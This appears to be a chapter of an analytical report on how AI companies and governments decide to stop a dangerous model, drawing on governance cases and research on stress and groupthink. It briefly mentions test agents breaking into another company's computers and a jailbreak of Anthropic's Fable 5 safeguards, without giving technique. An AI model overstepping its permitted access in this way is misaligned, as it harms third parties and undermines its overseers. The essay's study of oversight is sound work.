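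Google DeepMind is part of Alphabet. Under the 2025 version of DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, internal councils review the company's response when a model approaches a dangerous level of ability. DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, ranks above these councils, and Alphabet's chief executive and board rank above him. Alphabet's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold a majority of its shareholder votes. DeepMind spent years seeking a more independent legal structure, but Google ended those talks in 2021. DeepMind therefore has no counterpart to Anthropic's trust or OpenAI's nonprofit.

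### What Anthropic's public offering changed

Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a single new share that belongs jointly to the seven co-founders and carries 50.1% of the vote on general shareholder matters. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) explains that this lets the founders choose three of the seven directors, because the general vote elects those three. The trust elects the other four, as it has been entitled to do since February.

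Public investors therefore cannot vote out a management that stops a profitable model. Nor can the largest corporate backers, Amazon and Google, which held 14.6% and 13.4% of the company after the offering, in shares that carry no general vote. The founders' control has limits. If most of them cannot agree on how to use their share, its votes follow the split among ordinary shareholders (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). A serious quarrel among the founders could therefore give public investors the deciding vote on those three seats. The share disappears once the arrangement has had fewer than three founders for 90 days.

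It is less certain how independent the trust will be. Mowshowitz (2026) concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, and that it looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". The four current trustees are a global health executive, the head of a national security think tank, a former chair of the Federal Reserve and a physicist. They are well qualified to judge whether a chief executive is trustworthy, but would probably need help judging whether a test result justified a shutdown.

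After the offering, the same people still decide in the first hours of a crisis, but they face different pressures. Zinner reports that about $70.7 billion of Anthropic's contractual commitments fall due in the 12 months after September 2026, out of roughly $900 billion in total, nearly all for computing. Suppliers also have contractual rights over when the company can draw on some of its financing. Zinner found no evidence that any supplier has used these rights to influence a decision. Still, a long pause would cut revenue while Anthropic kept having to pay its bills. The roughly $117 billion that Anthropic expects to keep from the share sales makes a short pause easier to afford.

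### The removal of Sam Altman

OpenAI's board crisis of November 2023 is the best-documented case of people at an AI company using their formal authority against its most powerful figure, though it was about trust in the chief executive, not a model.

At the time, a nonprofit board of six controlled OpenAI's business. The board had a duty to the nonprofit's mission and no duty to maximise investors' returns. Its members included Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president. The other four, chief scientist Ilya Sutskever and outside directors Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, removed Altman on 17 November.

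Sutskever described the preparations in an October 2025 deposition. The outside directors had asked him for a memo, and he sent them 52 pages accusing Altman of lying and of setting executives against one another. Most of the screenshots in it came from Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer. Sutskever relied on her for events he had not seen himself, and testified that he had since learned how important first-hand knowledge is. The board told Murati of its decision the night before the dismissal, because it wanted her as interim chief executive. It did not consult Brockman, the wider staff or Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI. Microsoft learned of the decision minutes before the public did.

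The directors kept the plan secret because they expected Altman to defeat it. Sutskever sent his memo in a disappearing format, and testified that Altman would have found a way to stop the discussions if he had known about them. Toner has publicly given a similar reason. The directors also had an opportunity that might not last. Sutskever had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year, and had waited until most of the board was not obviously friendly with Altman. Sutskever agreed in his deposition that the process had been rushed, and blamed the board's inexperience.

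The board said in its public statement that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with it, but gave no examples. Sutskever told a staff meeting that afternoon that the board was doing its duty. The next day Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, told employees that the decision had nothing to do with malfeasance or the company's financial, safety or security practices. He called it a breakdown in communication. Investors heard little more than that. The board was asking people whose jobs and shares were at stake to accept a drastic decision without seeing the evidence.

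Murati soon began working to bring Altman back, and on 19 November the board replaced her with Emmett Shear, the former head of the streaming site Twitch. Microsoft offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and any colleagues who wanted to follow. More than 700 of about 770 employees, including Sutskever, then signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned. Altman's dismissal had also endangered a planned sale of employees' shares at a company valuation of about $86 billion. Late on 21 November the two sides agreed that Altman would return. He accepted an investigation and did not immediately regain his board seat. Of the four directors who had voted to remove Altman, only D'Angelo stayed on the board.

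The directors argue that they could not supervise a chief executive whose word they did not trust. Toner has said publicly that the board learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter and that Altman had repeatedly misinformed the board about safety processes. Murati's sworn testimony about a skipped safety review supports part of this complaint. Altman defended his honesty at the trial, but he has conceded that he should have handled a dispute with one director more carefully.

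OpenAI's new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate, and published a summary of its findings in March 2024. The firm concluded that trust between Altman and the old board had broken down, and that concerns about product safety or the pace of development had not caused the dismissal. It found that the board had the authority to remove him but that his conduct did not require removal, and that the directors had not expected the dismissal to destabilise the company. OpenAI commissioned the review and did not publish it in full, so it does not settle whether Altman misled the board.

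In Hermann's terms, the board believed it was a single group but found that it was part of a coalition. Four directors could remove Altman, but they needed the staff to keep the company together, and Microsoft had offered the staff jobs. The directors were probably right that Altman would have resisted if they had warned him. But because they kept the plan secret, they could not find out whether Murati and the other executives would stand by it. They also had no persuasive explanation ready when people demanded one.

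### Authority that other people accept

Chester Barnard, a telephone company president who wrote about management, argued in *The Functions of the Executive* (1938) that an order has authority only if the people who receive it accept it. He thought most employees have a "zone of indifference", a range of orders they follow without asking whether they agree. An instruction to stop a test probably falls within that zone for most engineers, but the dismissal of a popular chief executive just before a share sale did not.

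The 2023 episode therefore does not show that employees would defy an order to stop a dangerous model. The board's order threatened their leader and their savings, and they had no evidence of any danger. A safety committee that could show them a model breaking into other companies' systems would be in a much stronger position. The stops that OpenAI made in 2026 do not test this either, because the management that employees had fought to keep supported those stops. A shutdown that the chief executive opposed would be harder, because the committee would need engineers willing to carry out its order and able to do so without the chief executive's help.

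Some employees might now welcome such an order. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, Axios, 24 November 2026) reported that many employees at the two companies no longer believe their most powerful internal models can be released safely. It draws on more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Researchers and employees said they feared executives would choose profits over safety, and several thought executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were.

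OpenAI responded that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe" and that the company's responsibility begins in training. It said it might slow down or hold back "even when it costs us", and pointed out that it had delayed a recent model's early training to do more security work.

The employees were predicting what executives would do, and the article does not describe a case in which executives overruled a safety recommendation for money. The sample is also small and probably unrepresentative, with two dozen anonymous people, some of them outside the companies. Even so, the doubts the article reports could affect whether a decision would hold. In 2023 nearly all of OpenAI's staff backed the chief executive. If many employees now doubt the leadership on safety, they might resist an order to continue,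 or at least be slower to resist a board that ordered a stop. But many own shares, and nobody knows how they would act if a stop threatened the value of those shares.

### When a government joins the decision

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public, a version of Claude Mythos 5 with safeguards to block dangerous requests. Anthropic considered Mythos 5 itself too capable at hacking for general release. Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, soon found a jailbreak, a way past Fable 5's safeguards.

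*The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon promptly told Anthropic about the problem. Then on 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it on a call with the White House scheduled for another purpose. Officials encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, which he did the same day. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies also called officials that evening or the next morning.

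Accounts of the next day differ. A government official told Axios that the administration had spent hours early on Friday 12 June trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source on Anthropic's side described a 1 p.m. call in which the company was given 90 minutes to take both models down but no details of the threat. Anthropic did not take them down in that time. At 5:21 p.m. it received an order barring all foreign nationals, even those on its own staff, from using the models, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). By about 10 p.m. Anthropic had taken both models offline for everyone because it could not check its users' nationality.

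Anthropic complied with the order but publicly disagreed with it, arguing that the jailbreak was narrow and had exposed only minor flaws that other public models could also find. It later reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that in one case Fable had produced code showing how to exploit a flaw, and that all eight of the other models it tested could do the same. Katie Moussouris, a security executive to whom Anthropic had shown Amazon's report, told Axios that the government's response went well beyond what the report contained.

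The administration's complaint was partly about Anthropic's attitude. Albergotti (2026), in *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, quotes David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, alleging that Amodei had called the jailbreak minor and refused to fix it. Albergotti also reports, citing one unnamed source, that officials suspected a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic says nobody raised this in the talks. If both accounts are true, the company spent that Friday arguing about a jailbreak while the government was also concerned about who had access to Mythos.

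Politics may also have played a part. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, notes that the administration had already ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after the company sought to bar their use in autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. Sacks denied any connection. The public record does not show which motive counted most, and many of the accounts come from unnamed people with a stake in the dispute.

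It does show how quickly a government can take over such a decision. The request and the deadline did not work, but a written order backed by criminal and civil penalties took effect in less than five hours. Charlie Bullock, a legal researcher quoted by Herrera and Nolan, thought the order was "on very shaky legal ground", but Anthropic obeyed it. The company was preparing to sell shares to the public, and a court challenge would have taken much longer than one evening. OpenAI's board had the stronger legal position in 2023, but it could not impose comparable penalties on the people who defied it.

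Undoing the decision took much longer. In a letter, the Commerce Department let some US organizations use Mythos 5 again from 26 June, which Fortune (2026) also reported. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also blocked more harmless requests. The company had also promised the government expanded early access to its most capable models and their safeguards, so that officials could test both before a broad release.

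Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that officials also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners. One administration official told Axios that any model at the level of Mythos or above would have to go through the government. So, at least for the most capable American models, the decision unit for a release now looks like a coalition that includes the White House.

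The dispute is weaker evidence about what a government would do in an incident. Nobody had reported any harm from the jailbreak, and the government was forcing a stop that the company opposed. A company that wanted to stop a model already running on someone else's computers would need a different kind of help. An order this broad could also do damage in a real emergency. It would have cut off Anthropic's own foreign employees from the models, perhaps including people needed to repair the safeguards.

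The two sides also had no agreed way to judge how serious a jailbreak was. Anthropic has since begun drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score a jailbreak on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into an attack and how easily others could find it. On 12 June Anthropic argued mainly about the first two and did not persuade officials.

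## What danger and time pressure do to judgement

An executive with undisputed authority to stop a model must still judge whether to, perhaps while frightened, rushed and short of sleep. Several psychological theories predict that people in this state decide badly. The evidence for these theories is patchier than their reputation suggests, and some professionals make good decisions within minutes when lives are at stake.

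### Threat and rigidity

*Threat Rigidity Effects in Organizational Behavior* (Staw, Sandelands and Dutton, 1981) proposed that individuals, groups and organizations all become more rigid under threat. Amabile and Conti (1999) applied the theory to a company cutting its workforce. They define a threat as an outside event or circumstance that people expect to harm their vital interests.

According to the theory, people under threat take in less information, through fewer channels, and fewer and more senior people make the decisions. Both changes push the organization towards the response it knows best. That response may well be right if the danger resembles earlier ones, and the organization then gains by acting quickly. If the danger is new, the organization may commit firmly to the wrong response after cutting itself off from the people who could have pointed out the mistake.

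OpenAI's repair of its package store in July 2026 is weak evidence for the theory that threat pushes people towards familiar responses. The repair looks like a familiar response to an unfamiliar problem, but staff who felt no threat might have done the same. When the on-call staff let the run continue in June, the problem seems to have been that they weren't alarmed enough.

Staw and colleagues based their argument on existing research rather than new data. Later experiments support some parts better than others. In *Group Decision Making Under Threat*, Gladstein and Reilly (1985) observed 24 groups in a management simulation lasting several days. The groups used less information under threat, but control did not pass to fewer people. In *Group Decision Making Under Stress*, Driskell and Salas (1991) found that people under stress became more willing to accept information from a partner,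 even when they had the higher status. This is almost the opposite of what the theory predicts, and suggests that a frightened chief executive may still listen to an engineer who can reach them.

*Old Habits Die Hard* (DeBode, Mazzei and colleagues, 2025) reviews four decades of research on threat-rigidity theory. It concludes that researchers often invoke the theory without keeping to its assumptions, and have yet to work out which threats produce rigidity and in what circumstances. Leaders should probably take the narrowing of information seriously as a risk, and treat the rest of the theory as a hypothesis.

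### When people choose carefully

In 1977 the psychologists Irving Janis and Leon Mann gave a more detailed account. In their conflict model, stress comes from having to choose between options that all carry risks. A moderate amount helps people examine their options, but with too little they don't bother, and with too much they can't. How people respond depends on their answers to four questions, which they may never ask aloud.

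| Question | What people tend to do if the answer is no |
|---|---|
| Is it risky to carry on as before? | Carry on and ignore the warning |
| Is it risky to switch to the obvious alternative? | Adopt whatever others recommend most strongly |
| Is there hope of finding something better? | Defensive avoidance: delay, pass the decision to someone else, or talk up the least bad option |
| Is there enough time to look for it? | Hypervigilance: seize the first option that promises relief |

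If all four answers are yes, people search for relevant information and evaluate it carefully before choosing. R2 Resilience's *Decision Making* (2022) calls such people "vigilant".

Defensive avoidance is easy to mistake for prudence. An executive who believes that stopping would ruin the company and that continuing might cause a disaster can always order more tests. That is prudent only if some possible result would change the decision; otherwise it is procrastination. Hypervigilance is more likely when someone else sets the deadline, as when US officials gave Anthropic 90 minutes to withdraw two models in June 2026. In that case, however, Anthropic let the deadline pass and kept arguing rather than taking the quickest way out.

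The one test of the model on executives considered here is *Strategic Organizational Decisions and Stress* (Tait, 1986), which surveyed executives at 263 manufacturing companies that had opened or expanded plants, or were planning to. Only one of its four measures of vigilance supported the model. But building a factory takes years, so few of these executives can have been close to panic, and a questionnaire is a poor way to detect avoidance. The model is mainly useful as a checklist. A leader can't easily become less afraid, but can often get more time, for example by pausing a test that engineers can repeat later.

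### What leaders' words reveal

Psychologists can't put presidents through a war scare in a laboratory, so some of them score what leaders said and wrote during real ones. Their measure, integrative complexity, concerns the structure of a passage, whatever opinion it expresses. Suedfeld, Guttieri and Tetlock (2003), in *Assessing integrative complexity at a distance*, describe the method. Coders give each paragraph a score from 1 to 7:

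- 1 means that the writer sees the matter from one side only.
- 3 means that the writer recognises at least two legitimate viewpoints or aspects but does not connect them.
- 5 means that the writer connects them, for instance by describing a trade-off.
- 7 means that a general principle explains how the connections work.

Even numbers are for passages that fall between the odd-numbered scores. A memo saying only that a model is dangerous and must be removed would score 1. A memo that weighed the danger against researchers' need to study the model would probably score about 5.

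Researchers pick at least five paragraphs at random for each person and period, and average the scores. Coders must first reach a correlation of 0.85 with an expert's scores. In archival work, researchers also remove as many clues as they can about who wrote a passage and when (Suedfeld, Tetlock and Streufert, 1992, *Conceptual/integrative complexity*).

In the best-known study, *Integrative Complexity of Communications in International Crises* (1977), Suedfeld and Tetlock scored the complexity of diplomatic messages from five crises. Two of these, in 1914 and in Korea in 1950, ended in war. The other three ended peacefully: the Agadir crisis of 1911 (a clash between France and Germany over Morocco), the Berlin blockade of 1948 and the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962. Leaders' messages were significantly less complex in the crises that led to war. As the climax approached, complexity fell in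 1914 and rose in 1962.

Five crises is a very small sample, and they differed in many ways besides how their leaders thought. Most of the early research also came from one small group, Peter Suedfeld and his students, as he acknowledges in *The cognitive processing of politics and politicians* (2010).

A more basic objection is that leaders choose their words for effect. A government may simplify its statements to look firm, or make them subtle to look reasonable, whatever its members think in private. If so, private documents should show less change than public ones. Suedfeld, Guttieri and Tetlock report that two studies found such a difference and three did not. One of the two, *The Integrative Complexity of American Decision Makers in The Cuban Missile Crisis* (Guttieri, Wallace and Suedfeld, 1995), found that American leaders' private remarks were significantly more complex than their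 public statements. However, the complexity of a government's statements tends to fall before it launches a surprise attack, even though it would then have good reason to sound open to compromise.

That last result raises a different problem, because the intended victim's complexity does not fall. The attacker has already decided, so a low score may show that deliberation is over, and it is weak evidence about whether stress damaged it. Strategic wording is an even bigger problem for an AI company. Lawyers and press officers are likely to have worked on a public statement about an incident, so scoring it would reveal little about how the chief executive was thinking.

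*The integrative complexity of the heads of government* (Morrison, 2023) drew on far more data: 1.3 million computer-scored paragraphs from 95 American, British and Soviet or Russian leaders, and 142 crises between 1918 and 2019. Complexity was low before crises began, with a coefficient of −1.07 (*p* = 0.010). If this comes from an ordinary logistic regression on raw scores, a score one point higher went with about a third of the odds of a crisis (*e*<sup>−1.07</sup> ≈ 0.34). But one point is a big difference here, because the average scores for whole crises ran only from 1.29 to 2.58.

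Leaders also responded more forcefully in crises where their complexity was lower, but this link was no longer significant once Morrison controlled for how grave the threat was and whether violence had set off the crisis. Leaders' complexity was slightly higher (by 0.11 points, *p* = 0.01) when a crisis threatened their country's existence or threatened it with grave damage. This result conflicts most with threat rigidity, which predicts that complexity falls under threat.

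Computer scoring may have missed some of what human coders would have seen. *The Complexity Construct in Political Psychology* (Suedfeld, 2010) compared human and computer scores for statements by Georgia's president before and during the 2008 war with Russia. Only the human scores rose and fell with the tension. Suedfeld tested a different program from Morrison's, so Morrison's may not have the same problem.

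The two sets of results are compatible if danger first makes leaders think harder and then wears them out. In Suedfeld's cognitive manager model, people put more mental effort into problems that matter, until that effort runs short. Kennedy's advisers in 1962 roughly followed this pattern. Their thinking became more complex as they grasped the problem and weighed solutions, then less complex as options closed and no settlement appeared. The exceptions were John and Robert Kennedy, who knew of a secret offer to remove American missiles from Turkey. Janis and Mann would have expected this, since the brothers still had reason to hope. But they were only two people, and they may have differed from the others in other ways.

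This evidence doesn't show that complex thinkers decide better. The highest complexity score in Morrison's data is for Britain in 1936, when Hitler sent troops into the Rhineland and Britain did not use force to stop him. The lowest is for the United States in the Gulf of Tonkin crisis of 1964, which led deeper into the Vietnam War. In a later dissertation, *The relationship between political leaders' integrative complexity and the use of violence*, Morrison linked low complexity to more violence and more deaths, but found no significant link with whether leaders got what they wanted. If a model is attacking other companies' computers, a leader who considers only the reasons to switch it off may still make the right decision.

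### Fear, stress and lost sleep

Laboratory experiments can isolate stress much better, though the stress is mild and the stakes are low. Researchers typically have volunteers give a speech to unfriendly judges or hold a hand in icy water, then choose between gambles. In *Effects of Stress on Decisions under Uncertainty*, Starcke and Brand (2016) pooled 32 sets of results from 1,829 people. Stress increased risk-taking and reward-seeking by an average of about a sixth of a standard deviation (*d* = 0.17). If you picked one stressed and one unstressed person at random, the stressed one would make the riskier choice about 55% of the time, against 50% if stress had no effect.

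Fear seems to have the opposite effect. Across 68 samples with 9,544 participants, people who were more afraid or anxious took fewer risks and judged risks to be greater, with an average correlation of 0.22. That is equivalent to a *d* of about 0.45, so it is the larger effect, although results varied a lot between studies. In a crisis, whether fear pushes a leader to stop or to continue may depend on what the leader is afraid of. A leader who fears the model will see continuing as the risky choice, while one who fears losing to a competitor may think stopping is riskier.

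In most of these experiments the volunteers know the odds or can learn them, unlike leaders facing a new kind of model behaviour. Buckert, Schwieren and colleagues (2014), in *Acute stress affects risk taking but not ambiguity aversion*, tested 75 young adults with both known and unknown odds. Acute stress altered how they gambled when they knew the odds, but not how much they disliked unknown odds. The study is small, but its test with unknown odds is the one that resembles an AI incident.

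There is also no good evidence that stress makes people short-sighted. The meta-analysis *No effects of acute stress on monetary delay discounting* combined 11 studies of whether stressed people prefer a small sum now to a larger one later. The average effect was −0.18 (95% confidence interval −0.57 to 0.20), so a moderate effect remains possible.

There is better evidence that stress harms the mental abilities that careful choice relies on. *The effects of acute stress on core executive functions* (2016), another meta-analysis, found that stress impairs working memory, which holds information in mind while a person uses it, and cognitive flexibility, the ability to switch between ways of thinking. A leader comparing five options in a fast-moving call needs both. Writing the options down would at least reduce the load on working memory.

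Lost sleep matters more as a crisis enters its second or third day. Lim and Dinges (2010), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Impact of Short-Term Sleep Deprivation on Cognitive Variables*, combined results from 70 articles. Sleep loss greatly increased lapses on simple attention tasks, by 0.78 standard deviations. Accuracy on reasoning tests fell by only 0.13 standard deviations, a drop that could be due to chance.

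Tired executives cannot be relied on to reason well. Harrison and Horne (1999), in *One Night of Sleep Loss Impairs Innovative Thinking and Flexible Decision Making*, kept ten people awake for 36 hours. They still did well on a test of critical reasoning, but in a business game that kept changing, their play eventually collapsed because they stuck to strategies that no longer worked. The sample was very small, but the result suggests that a sleepless executive might follow a technical briefing well and then fail to change the plan when engineers find another copy of the model.

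### When to trust a fast decision

Gary Klein, a psychologist who studies experts at work, took a much more favourable view of quick decisions. In the 1980s, he and two colleagues investigated how commanders of firefighting crews choose what to do. The commanders usually thought of only one option, and it was good enough, though the researchers had expected them to compare two.

Klein's explanation is the recognition-primed decision model. A commander recognises a familiar type of fire, and a plausible action comes to mind. The commander then imagines carrying it out. If it seems likely to work, the crew does it. If it has a flaw, the commander adjusts it, and moves to the next most plausible action only if adjustment fails. Over ten or more years of fires and training, these commanders had learned how flames spread and what a house looks like before it collapses. Researchers have since found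 people deciding the same way in military command and on offshore oil installations.

Kahneman and Klein's *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* describes nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit who could tell that babies were developing dangerous infections before blood tests showed it, although they couldn't at first say how. Interviewers drew out the signs the nurses were using, some of which were not yet in the medical literature, and nurses at another hospital confirmed them.

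Experts also fail under pressure. In 1988 the crew of an American warship, the *Vincennes*, shot down an Iranian airliner by mistake. Daniel Kahneman, who later spent much of his career documenting errors of judgement, once assessed officer candidates for the Israeli army. He felt sure he could tell who would do well, even after results showed that the assessments barely predicted performance.

Kahneman and Klein wrote their 2009 article to find out where they disagreed about intuition, and ended up largely agreeing. Intuition deserves trust only when the signs people notice reliably predict what happens next, and when people have had a real chance to learn those patterns through long practice with quick, clear feedback. How confident someone feels is not a reliable guide to whether their intuition is right.

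An executive facing a first-of-its-kind AI incident most needs to predict what the model will do next, and that prediction doesn't meet the first condition. Fire behaves much as it did ten years ago, but developers replace their models every few months, and a new model may do things that no earlier one could. The executive can't confidently run Klein's mental simulation either. OpenAI's staff, for example, would have had to imagine test agents rebuilding a message board and breaking into another company.

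Other parts of the same incident are more regular. An experienced security engineer has seen many stolen passwords and compromised servers, so leaders should generally let that engineer act fast. But that experience doesn't extend to judging whether the model is safe to run again.

The second condition fails in a way that favours carrying on. A leader who lets a test continue gets quick, pleasant feedback when nothing happens, even if the decision was reckless, but nobody sees the harm that stopping a test may have prevented. An executive who has overruled twenty warnings without a disaster has had plenty of practice, but may have learned mainly that warnings are safe to ignore.

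## How group discussion goes wrong

Executives usually face a crisis with a few colleagues, who should catch the mistakes one person makes out of fear and haste but often don't. This may be because people in meetings mostly discuss what everyone already knows. There is better evidence for this explanation than for the best-known one, groupthink, which is Irving Janis's name for a group's pursuit of agreement at the expense of examining its options. Large parts of Janis's theory have done badly in tests.

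### Janis's model

In *Groupthink*, Janis tried to explain how able people could make terrible decisions together. His main example was the Bay of Pigs invasion of April 1961, when the United States landed about 1,400 Cuban exiles in Cuba to overthrow Fidel Castro, whose forces defeated them within three days. Janis thought President Kennedy's advisers were far too clever for stupidity to explain the plan, and blamed how they behaved as a group. He made the same case about the failure to prepare for Pearl Harbor, the escalation of the wars in Korea and Vietnam and, later, the Watergate cover-up. He contrasted these with two decisions he admired, the Marshall Plan to rebuild Europe and the handling of the Cuban Missile Crisis.

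*Beyond Fiasco* (Aldag and Fuller, 1993) sets out the finished model as a causal chain. In this model, groupthink needs a cohesive group, whose members are close and value belonging to it, but cohesion alone isn't enough. Groupthink becomes likely when the group is also cut off from outside opinion, has a leader who pushes a favoured option, lacks methodical procedures, or consists of people with similar backgrounds and beliefs. Stress adds to the risk, especially if members see little hope of a better solution than the leader's, or if recent failures, a very hard task or a moral dilemma have shaken their confidence.

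Under these conditions, members start to seek agreement for its own sake. Janis and Leon Mann saw this as the group version of defensive avoidance, the response they expected from a person who sees no good option. Members reassure one another instead of examining the danger, and they show eight symptoms of groupthink.

| Symptom | What members do | One of Janis's examples |
|---|---|---|
| Illusion of invulnerability | Feel safe and take extreme risks | The admiral at Pearl Harbor joked when his intelligence chief lost track of Japan's aircraft carriers |
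| Collective rationalization | Explain warnings away | After each setback in Vietnam, President Johnson's advisers decided that a little more effort would work |
| Belief in the group's morality | Leave ethical questions out | Kennedy moved to the next item after a senator set out his misgivings about the invasion |
| Stereotypes of opponents | Assume that rivals are weak, stupid or evil | Kennedy's advisers believed Castro's air force and army were feeble |
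| Pressure on dissenters | Make doubters feel disloyal | Johnson greeted one critic as "Mr. Stop-the-Bombing" |
| Self-censorship | Keep their doubts to themselves | Arthur Schlesinger, a Kennedy adviser, opposed the invasion in a memo but asked only timid questions in meetings |
| Illusion of unanimity | Take silence for agreement | Kennedy and two cabinet secretaries held widely differing assumptions about the plan |
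| Mindguards | Shield the group from unwelcome information | Secretary of State Dean Rusk did not pass on the objections of three officials |

According to Janis, such a group then decides badly in seven ways. It considers too few options and too few of its own objectives. It doesn't examine the risks of its preferred option or reconsider the options it has rejected. It makes little effort to get expert information, attends mainly to facts that support its preference, and has no plan in case things go wrong.

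Janis recommended nine precautions, many of which he took from the groups behind the Marshall Plan and the missile crisis:

- The leader asks every member to voice doubts, and accepts criticism of his or her own views.
- The leader doesn't state a preference at the start.
- Several groups work on the same question under different leaders.
- Members talk the options over with trusted colleagues outside the group and report the reactions.
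- Outside experts attend in turn and challenge the members.
- At each meeting somebody acts as devil's advocate and argues against the majority.
- When a rival is involved, the group spends time on the rival's warning signals and possible intentions.
- The group sometimes splits into subgroups, which meet separately and then compare conclusions.
- After a provisional decision, the group holds a "second-chance" meeting to air any remaining doubts.

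He admitted that open debate can take too long in a fast-moving crisis, and that bringing in outside groups makes leaks more likely. Both problems would be serious for an AI company with an unrepaired security flaw. But a leader loses nothing by keeping quiet at the start, and a company that has already paused the activity usually has time for a second meeting.

### Which parts predicted anything

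In 1992 Philip Tetlock and colleagues ran the most ambitious test of groupthink on historical cases, using seven decisions that Janis had analysed and three that he had only suggested. They used a standard set of statements about group behaviour to describe each group as historians had portrayed it, then compared these descriptions with profiles of an ideal groupthink group and an ideal careful one. *Alive and Well after 25 Years* (Esser, 1998) reports that all seven of the cases Janis had analysed matched his classification. The British cabinet's appeasement of Nazi Germany also matched groupthink. The failed attempt to rescue American hostages from Iran in 1980, in which eight American servicemen died, did not, so a group can deliberate with some care and still fail.

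Tetlock and colleagues also estimated which conditions led groups to seek agreement. Faults in organization and procedure, such as insulation and a leader who pushes one option, were strongly linked to it. Cohesion, which Janis thought essential, and stressful situations were only weakly linked. But ten cases are very few for a causal model, and the historians knew how each decision had turned out. Aldag and Fuller cite evidence that people who learn a group failed infer that the group must have worked badly, so historians studying a failed decision may have found faults in the meetings because they expected them.

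Experiments largely avoid this problem, because the researcher sets the conditions before anyone knows the result. Esser reviewed 11 of them. In one, Matie Flowers (1977) asked 40 student teams to decide what a school should do about an ageing teacher who could no longer keep order. Some teams were acquaintances and others were strangers. Flowers had trained half of the leaders to press for their own solution and half to invite discussion. Teams whose leaders invited discussion proposed more solutions and used more of the available facts, but whether members knew one another made no difference. In a later experiment by Carrie Leana, members of the *less* cohesive teams held back more. Janis predicted the opposite, but the result is not very surprising, since it can be easier to disagree with a friend than with a stranger.

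Leadership has the most consistent support as a cause of poor discussion. In four experiments, groups with directive or power-seeking leaders shared fewer facts or considered fewer solutions, and a fifth gave mixed results. Aldag and Fuller object that this is close to true by definition, because a leader who discourages discussion of alternatives will hear fewer of them. The objection is fair for the number of solutions but weaker for the number of facts. In three of these experiments, each member had some facts that the others lacked, and a leader can be directive even if members share those facts.

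The decision rule also seems to matter. Tatsuya Kameda and Shinkichi Sugimori found that groups made poorer decisions when they had to be unanimous than when a majority could decide. The same may be true of boards that seek consensus, but a single experiment is weak evidence.

Won-Woo Park ran the widest test in 2000, having 64 groups of four students act out a difficult decision and checking 23 links in Janis's chain. Aldag (2022), in *Groupthink*, counts two links that came out as Janis predicted and seven that were significant in the opposite direction. At the usual 5% level, 23 tests would produce about one significant result by chance even if nothing were related, so the two confirmations prove little. The seven reversals suggest that parts of the model are backwards, at least for students with nothing at stake.

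### The Bay of Pigs and Vietnam reconsidered

In 1998 Roderick Kramer re-examined two of the cases behind Janis's theory, the Bay of Pigs and Vietnam, using declassified documents, oral histories and memoirs that Janis hadn't had. He concluded that the advisers' wish to remain a close group had mattered much less than Janis thought. In Kramer's account, Kennedy and Johnson judged their options mainly by the political consequences, and each wanted to avoid a loss he considered politically unacceptable. Kennedy went ahead with the invasion because cancelling it would have hurt him politically, so a more or less close-knit group of advisers might have made little difference.

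Gleijeses (2009), in *Ships in the Night*, used declassified records and interviews with participants to argue that the CIA and the White House had misunderstood each other. The CIA expected Kennedy to send in American forces if the landing was failing. The White House thought the exiles could escape to the mountains and fight on as guerrillas. Janis had also noticed the differing assumptions and called them an illusion of unanimity. But people with no desire for harmony can also fail to compare assumptions, because each side takes its own for granted.

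Janis's evidence that Schlesinger kept quiet is still sound, because it comes from Schlesinger's memoir. But his silence explains less than it seems to, because Kennedy already knew about the objections from the memo. If Schlesinger had spoken up, he would have informed only the other advisers.

Kramer's argument is more worrying for an AI company, because a better-run meeting does little to help when leaders understand the risk but fear the delay more. That may have been true of the OpenAI executives who received the two employees' warning about monitoring.

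### What is left of groupthink

Robert Baron (2005) accepted that the symptoms of groupthink are real but argued that Janis had the causes wrong. He wrote that self-censorship, pressure on dissenters and illusions of consensus occur in all sorts of groups, and that Janis's conditions aren't necessary for them and often don't make them worse. Baron proposed three other conditions: members identify with the group, the group has a recognisable view on the issue, and members doubt their own ability to judge it.

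If Baron is right, a company can't protect itself by checking whether its executives are too friendly with one another. An emergency call may bring together engineers, lawyers and directors who hardly know each other, to discuss model behaviour that none of them has seen before. Janis would have worried less about such a group, but Baron's third condition suggests it is at greater risk, because people who are unsure of their own judgement tend to adopt other people's.

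But if most groups show the symptoms, as he argues, the symptoms can't explain why a few groups meet with disaster. In *Group Dynamics in Top Management Teams*, Peterson, Owens and colleagues (1998) compared the leadership of seven Fortune 500 companies at a successful time and an unsuccessful one. On the whole, the failing teams fit the description of groupthink better. But the successful teams also had some of its supposed symptoms, including cohesion and strong, opinionated leaders, and some failing teams argued until they split into factions. An executive team that rarely quarrels is therefore not obviously in trouble.

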